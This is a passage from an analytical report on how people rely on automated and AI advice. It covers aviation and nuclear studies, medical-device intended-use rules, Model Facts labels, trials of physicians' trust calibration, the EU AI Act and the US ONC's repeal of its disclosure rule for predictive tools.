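The message was aimed at the right people at the right moment, which a standing disclaimer can't do, but it gave no information about what was wrong with the advice. Someone who has misjudged a recommendation and is told to look harder may look harder at the same misleading detail.

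### Trained operators

Most of the people in these experiments were not professionals, but Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flying hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and were prompted to do so when their performance slipped. The automation was 90% reliable in two trials and 70% reliable in the other two.

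The aviators used the automation at similar rates in both conditions. Those who generally trusted technology more also reported more trust in this automation, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. Their use depended far more on the task. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

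Aviators' trust can track reliability perfectly even if they use a 70% system and a 90% system to a similar extent. Reliance is a yes-or-no decision with a threshold, and both systems may have cleared it. For example, an aviator who is busy with three other tasks and would get the fourth right only 60% of the time would be right to hand it to either system. Ranes and colleagues similarly propose that aviators found both levels "good enough". People scored better the more time the automation was on, although they did not find the work any less demanding.

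Other explanations are possible. Seventeen people are too few to detect a modest difference, and five minutes is little time to learn how reliable a system is. The training covered the rules and controls, but the report does not mention whether aviators were told what level of reliability to expect. An experiment that told them would directly test the effect of a stated error rate on professionals.

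Nuclear control rooms provide the most realistic setting and some of the least expected results. In *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson found that making conventional plant automation more observable helped licensed operators in full-scale simulators. The benefit did not clearly extend to a more autonomous system, the kind that people must understand from a distance.

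A year earlier, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, the pair had looked for a trade-off familiar from laboratory research, in which automating more of a job improves people's performance while the automation works but makes them cope worse when it fails. They did not find it. Control-room crews rehearse failures and follow written procedures, which may protect them from a problem that affects students in short laboratory sessions. If so, laboratory results, whether alarming or reassuring, can't be assumed to apply to a workplace until someone has checked how its staff train.

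### What carries over to language-model agents

Some of these lessons apply to any machine. A firm should tell users the system's specific limits before they first use it, remind them of the limits they seldom encounter, and avoid a name that contradicts those limits. In the finance office, a reminder about foreign receipts would help an officer who sees one a month more than an officer who sees ten a day.

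Other lessons depend on features that language-model agents lack. Adaptive cruise control does one job, and engineers can list the conditions in which its sensors fail. A language model will attempt nearly anything an officer types and may fail when only the wording changes, so nobody can describe its limits as completely as Beggiato described those of cruise control. A firm can come closer by narrowing the job, for example by having the assistant check claims through a fixed form instead of an open chat.

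Drivers also learn within seconds when cruise control fails to slow for a car ahead, which is how the badly informed groups in the simulator caught up. The finance officer gets no such signal, so an incomplete notice would probably mislead her for much longer.

Agent transparency is harder to achieve with a language model than with the patrol agent. The patrol agent's reasons could come from wind readings and fuel gauges, which exist apart from the agent. A language model's explanation of its verdict is more generated text, and it may not match whatever produced the verdict. It is safer to display things the officer can inspect without the model's help, such as the receipt and the policy clause.

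One advantage agents have over cars is that they can wait for help. A Level 3 car that needs help gives the driver only seconds to respond, and the trusting drivers in Körber's study were too slow. An expenses assistant can leave a claim unpaid until an officer looks at it, so a slow or distracted officer does no damage as long as the assistant stops when it should.

Firms could also copy the training that Ranes and colleagues gave their aviators, who practised each task until they were competent before the trials began, even though they already flew for a living. Office staff often get only a notice and a login. An officer could spend an hour on 20 old claims whose correct verdicts the auditors know, including several foreign ones that the assistant got wrong. This would let the officer see the failures the notice describes before they do any harm.

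## Medicine and the legal duty to state intended use

Firms outside medicine can usually decide whether to give their software a role definition, but regulators in the United States and the European Union require the maker of a medical device to state the device's *intended use* (EU law uses "intended purpose"). This statement covers what the device is for, who should use it on which patients, and under what conditions. Medicine is the clearest test of role definitions because the law makes them compulsory, wrongly accepting or rejecting an output can injure someone, and a later diagnosis often shows whether the output was right.

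### What a stated use settles

US regulations define intended use by the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a device's labelling. The EU's AI Act takes into account what the provider states in its sales material as well as in its instructions. So a maker cannot rely on a narrow scope in the manual if it advertises a broader one. California's regulator made much the same complaint about Autopilot.

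The use a maker states for a medical device determines what the maker has to prove. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, judges the evidence against that use, and the maker has to go back to the agency to claim a major new one. The stated use can also determine whether the device or a clinician makes the diagnosis. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, mention a tool that the FDA has cleared to diagnose diabetic eye disease by itself, with a technician operating it, instead of advising an eye specialist.

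The stated intended use can affect whether the FDA reviews the software at all. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker doesn't intend them to rely mainly on the software. Makers therefore benefit from being able to say that the doctor decides. But that claim describes the reliance the maker intends, and a busy doctor may rely on the software far more.

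American law also lets doctors use an authorised device for purposes its maker never claimed, and new purposes come up easily. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built to predict, on admission, which patients would die in hospital. The team that built it agreed with its clinicians to use it to start early conversations about goals of care and palliative care. Somebody then asked whether it could also help choose patients for intensive care.

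The question sounded harmless, but it reminded the team of an earlier Microsoft Research model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. That model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true because doctors sent them to intensive care. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die on an ordinary ward. A model trained on these records would correctly rate the asthmatic patients as less than half as likely to die as the others. A hospital that used the rating to decide who needed less care would then withdraw the intensive care that kept their death rate at 5% instead of 20%.

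In the invented finance office, the assistant made more mistakes on foreign receipts. The pneumonia model, by contrast, could be accurate on every patient and still be dangerous, because the hospital would be using its prediction to answer a different question. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem, so somebody has to state what the prediction is for.

### The Model Facts label

Sendak and colleagues responded with a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, based on the product information for food, drugs and devices. They illustrated it with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

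| Field | What it contains | Matching part of a role definition |
|---|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Which model this is, and the hospital and release the label applies to | Label |
| Summary | A short account of the model | Label and scope |
| Mechanism | How the model calculates its risk score | None (in Lee and See's terms, this is process) |
| Validation and performance | Test results, including results for local patients, with links to publications | Limits, in the form of a track record |
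| Uses and directions | The target patients and the task | Scope |
| Warnings | When not to use the model | Limits and decision authority |
| Other information | Further links | None |

According to Sendak and colleagues, publications about medical models rarely discuss uses or warnings, though this information would help clinicians most. The sepsis label has four warnings. Clinicians should use the model only where it has been evaluated. They should not use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. The model should not assign treatment automatically.

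Unlike the notice on the skin-lesion system, two of these warnings cover cases a clinician can recognise. She knows whether her patient is in intensive care, and the chart shows whether the patient has already had sepsis. The hospital's software could identify these patients too and hide the score, so the hospital doesn't need to rely on her reading the label. The warning about untested settings is harder to apply at the bedside and better suited to the managers who decide where to install the model.

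Sendak and colleagues also doubt that clinicians can act on the AUC, a common measure of performance. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. It doesn't depend on how common the condition is, so a model can have the same AUC in two hospitals and give many more false alarms in one of them. This is one reason they want each hospital to write its own label with its own results, update it with each version, and have a committee approve it, as hospitals do for medicines.

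They did not test whether the label works. They presented it as a draft for others to criticise and wrote that its structure needed rigorous evaluation. Researchers had already run several randomised trials of a similar label, the "drug facts box", which sets out a medicine's benefits and harms for patients. Those trials give some reason to think a well-designed box can inform people, but a patient choosing a medicine has time to read, while a clinician may get a sepsis alert in the middle of something else.

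### Labels for patients

In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea for patients. They designed eight phone screens for a summary, functionality, directions, warnings, accuracy, limitations, clinicians' recommendations and regulatory status. They made one set for a hypothetical smartwatch app, AF Watch, which detects atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), and another for a tool that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. They then asked 18 heart patients for their reactions.

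The patients wanted more detail. They also cared about what Yoo and colleagues call extrinsic cues, such as whether a regulator had cleared the tool and whether their own doctors recommended it. These cues can be informative, because a patient can't test a heart monitor herself and can reasonably ask whether someone competent has. But Yoo and colleagues write that the ultimate goal of AI documentation is to foster trust so that people adopt the system, and they define trust as willingness to adopt and keep using it. A label that persuaded readers to adopt a poor device would meet this goal but miscalibrate their trust. Yoo and colleagues didn't test whether the screens helped anyone make better decisions.

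A true accuracy figure can mislead patients. The accuracy screen in the AF Watch summary gives 84%, and many patients would probably take this to mean that an alert is 84% likely to be right. If the app is right for 84% of people with atrial fibrillation and 84% of people without it, the chance that an alert is right depends on how common the condition is among its users. Among 1,000 watch owners of whom 20 have the condition, the app would correctly alert about 17 and wrongly alert about 157, so only about one alert in ten would be right. Among 1,000 heart clinic patients of whom 300 have the condition, it would correctly alert 252 and wrongly alert 112, so about 69% of alerts would be right. The label would be more useful if it gave the share of correct alerts among people like the reader.

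Bracic and colleagues tested the effect of such statements on a larger scale. Around the end of 2024, they asked 3,000 American adults to imagine seeing a doctor about a rash, with an AI making the first diagnosis from a photograph. Each person compared six pairs of visits whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a visit.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
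|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital | No certification | 11.1 |
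| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. People gave most weight to performance, which is what supporters of the informing view would hope for. Less encouragingly, when people read that developers had trained the AI on data disproportionately from white, male and wealthy patients, they liked the visits neither more nor less than when they read nothing about the data. Women, whom such data would serve worse, did not differ significantly from men in how they weighed the features. Perhaps people assume the data are biased when they read nothing about them, or perhaps they don't see what biased data would mean for their own rash.

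The survey can't show whether people's trust was well placed. A clinician's presence reassured them, but Bracic and colleagues deliberately did not examine whether she would catch the AI's mistakes. The studies of clinicians suggest that she would often miss them.

### Asking physicians to calibrate their trust

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested a simple intervention at a Japanese university hospital. They gave 20 physicians 20 written cases from real patients, each with a medical history and a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, a program that questions patients on a tablet in the waiting room. The physicians had three minutes per case to give up to three diagnoses of their own. The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the correct diagnosis in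 half of them.

Ten physicians also had to consider, for every case, whether the correct diagnosis was on the list and answer yes or no, a prompt the researchers called trust calibration. These physicians diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The groups were small and the difference was not significant, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.5 cases in 20 to a gain of less than one. A gain of three cases, which the researchers had planned the study to detect, therefore looks unlikely.

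The prompted physicians judged the list correctly in 61.5% of cases. The table breaks down their 200 judgments.

| | Physician thought the diagnosis was on the list | Physician thought it was not |
|---|---|---|
| It was on the list | 87 | 13 |
| It was not on the list | 64 | 36 |

The prompted physicians accepted 87% of the good lists and 64% of the bad ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but mostly said yes. Asked afterwards how accurate they expected the program to be, they gave an average of 72.5%, compared with 45% among the physicians without the prompt. That difference was not significant either, but it is suggestive because 72.5% is close to the share of cases in which the prompted physicians had said yes (75.5%). They got no feedback on the right answers, so their estimates may only reflect how often they had said yes over the 20 cases.

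Physicians in the study diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had judged the list correctly, and 20.8% when they had not. Sakamoto and colleagues report that this link remained strong after they adjusted for the physician's sex and experience and for how common and typical the disease was. The link alone does not show that better calibration would improve diagnosis.

A simpler explanation is that physicians did better when the right diagnosis was on the list. It was there in 87 of the 123 cases in which they judged the list correctly, compared with 13 of the other 77. The adjustment doesn't seem to have included whether the list was right. If physicians found the diagnosis in 73% of cases when it was on the list and 10% when it wasn't, regardless of how they judged the list, they would have made 67 correct diagnoses out of 123 and 16 out of 77, which matches the actual results. Knowledge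 may also explain part of the link, because a physician who recognises appendicitis can both diagnose it and see that it is on the list.

The prompt also gave physicians no information about where the program fails, so the study tested a general reminder, not a role definition. A scope statement would have needed a pattern of errors to describe. In these 20 cases, the list was right for 4 of the 8 uncommon diseases, 6 of the 12 common ones, and 2 of the 4 patients with unusual symptoms, so physicians would have gained nothing by being warier of the program on rare or unusual cases. The researchers had selected the cases for balance, so a pattern might still exist among the hospital's other patients.

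### What the wider research on clinicians shows

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of them analyzed right and wrong advice separately, and these often found that wrong advice made clinicians' decisions worse. In the studies that compared the two, clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and they rated it as less useful. The Japanese physicians also accepted fewer bad lists than good ones, but they still accepted far too many bad ones.

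The review also suggests that more information about a system does not reliably help. Of 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two studies, experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice, which suggests that medical knowledge may protect people better than knowledge of the software. Greater knowledge of AI had no effect on performance in one study and worsened it in another.

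The closest evidence on the effect of a Model Facts label is a single study in which seeing a system's performance figures made clinicians trust it more. That finding is about attitudes, and none of the studies described here measured whether a label like Sendak and colleagues' leads clinicians to accept more correct advice and less incorrect advice.

Under-reliance is a problem in medicine too. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians with a chatbot did no better at diagnosis than those without one, although the chatbot alone did better than both groups. They also cite hospitals where the system made no difference to patients because clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgment. A label full of warnings could make under-reliance worse. However, only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, and 12 used a simulated AI.

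Even without a label, some clinicians trust AI for some patients but not others. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. Three-quarters would trust an AI's recommendation for a stable patient, but only 44% would for a critically ill one. This could be a sensible response to higher stakes, or it could reflect a belief that AI performs worse on very sick patients. Performance figures for each group of patients could confirm or correct that belief. The cases were hypothetical and had no right answers, so the survey can't show whether the staff were right to trust AI less for critically ill patients.

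### The European duties

The EU's AI Act covers medical AI through its rules for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and arrangements for human oversight. These instructions come close to a full role definition. The hospital, as deployer, must follow them, so European law binds the user more tightly than American device law binds a doctor.

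Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. An inspector can check whether people are able to override and stop a system. The awareness requirement assumes that people who know about a bias will resist it, and the Japanese experiment gives little support for this. Its prompt made physicians ask themselves in every case whether the program was right, and they still judged 64% of the wrong lists correct.

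These articles do not apply yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists by name, including triage of emergency patients. The later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, the EU's medical device rules still require makers to state a device's intended purpose and supply instructions.

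Article 50 creates the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty already applies and covers far more systems, but it doesn't require the provider to state what the system is for or where it fails. For example, Article 50 gives a patient who asks a hospital's chatbot about chest pain no right to know whether anyone has tested it on such questions.

### The American health-records rule

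In the United States, the FDA's labelling rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device. For a while, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health-record systems, covered much of the rest. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system.

ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers of certified systems to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The attributes included the tool's output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers had to give users access to a plain-language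 version within the records system. They had until the end of 2024 to comply.

The requirement was about two years old when ONC proposed to abolish it in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had told the agency that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the attributes. ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that the rule had led any hospital to drop a deficient algorithm. It concluded that it had been "incorrect" to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals and clinicians. It also wanted to cut developers' costs and to comply with a presidential order on removing barriers to AI.

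This is a rare case of a regulator asking whether anyone reads a role definition, but the evidence was thin. The rule had been in force for less than a year, the report that clinicians ignored the attributes came from the companies that paid to supply them, and a lack of public evidence is weak proof when few people have looked. ONC had also justified the rule partly by its effect on purchasing, estimating that better sepsis detection could save up to $3 billion over ten years if hospitals used the information to choose more accurate models. Hospitals could use the attributes this way even if doctors rarely opened them at the bedside.

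ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) defended the requirement and compared the attributes to a nutrition label. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 it had proposed to remove. But the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, abolishes all the source-attribute requirements and the related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, as Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports. It takes effect on 28 December 2026.

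A hospital that wants the information afterwards will often have to negotiate for it. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers that customer contracts, non-discrimination laws and, for some tools, FDA requirements may still bind them. Large hospitals with their own lawyers and data scientists will probably negotiate better than small rural ones.

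### Evidence about users, or accountability

Lawmakers can defend these duties by arguing that people who read a statement of scope will judge more accurately when to rely on the system, or that someone must be answerable for what the system does and a written scope makes this possible.

The argument from behaviour is weak on present evidence. Clinicians' decisions don't reliably improve when they get more information about a system, and none of the studies above tested how a Model Facts label affects decisions. The evidence from outside medicine is better only for statements that identify recognisable cases, such as the correct description of cruise control. That evidence would support a modest requirement to show a warning next to the patients it concerns, once a trial has found that the warning helps. A hospital could easily run such a trial with the sepsis model by showing the warning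 about earlier episodes on some wards and not on others, then comparing how often staff acted on right and wrong scores.

A written scope helps establish who is accountable for harm, even if clinicians never read it. Suppose a hospital uses the sepsis model in intensive care and a patient dies after a falsely low score. The hospital has to explain itself if the label ruled out this use, and the developer does if the label didn't mention it. Without a written scope, each can blame the other. This justifies requiring developers to state a scope, keep every version of it, test the system against it, and show it to regulators, buyers and injured patients.

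But the argument from accountability also depends on someone being responsible for the record and using it. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, interviewed 55 people who work in or with European hospitals and found that it was not always clear who was accountable for introducing an AI tool as a whole. Legal, security and data-protection departments each had a say, and even those involved found the purchasing process hard to reconstruct. In such a hospital, instructions for use can satisfy the law even though no one is responsible for acting on them.

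ONC's case for repeal is therefore strong against the first argument but weaker against the second. The agency had no evidence of clinicians using the attributes, but an investigator might need them only after something has gone wrong, perhaps years later.

Neither argument supports Article 50 very well. In the British persuasion experiment, labelling the chatbot as AI changed almost nothing, because nearly everyone already knew. The better defence is that people are entitled not to be deceived about what they are talking to. That justifies a short, truthful notice and a chatbot that says it is AI when asked, but not a claim that the notice protects anyone from bad advice.

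Accountability can also go wrong by shifting blame to the last person involved. When a maker warns against automated treatment, it puts on record that the doctor decides. But if she has three minutes for each patient and can't see why a score is low, she is in much the same position as the bankers who had to defend refusals they hadn't made. To reduce wrong diagnoses, and not just record who made them, a regulator would also have to look at her working conditions and at whether the software should show a score for that patient at all.
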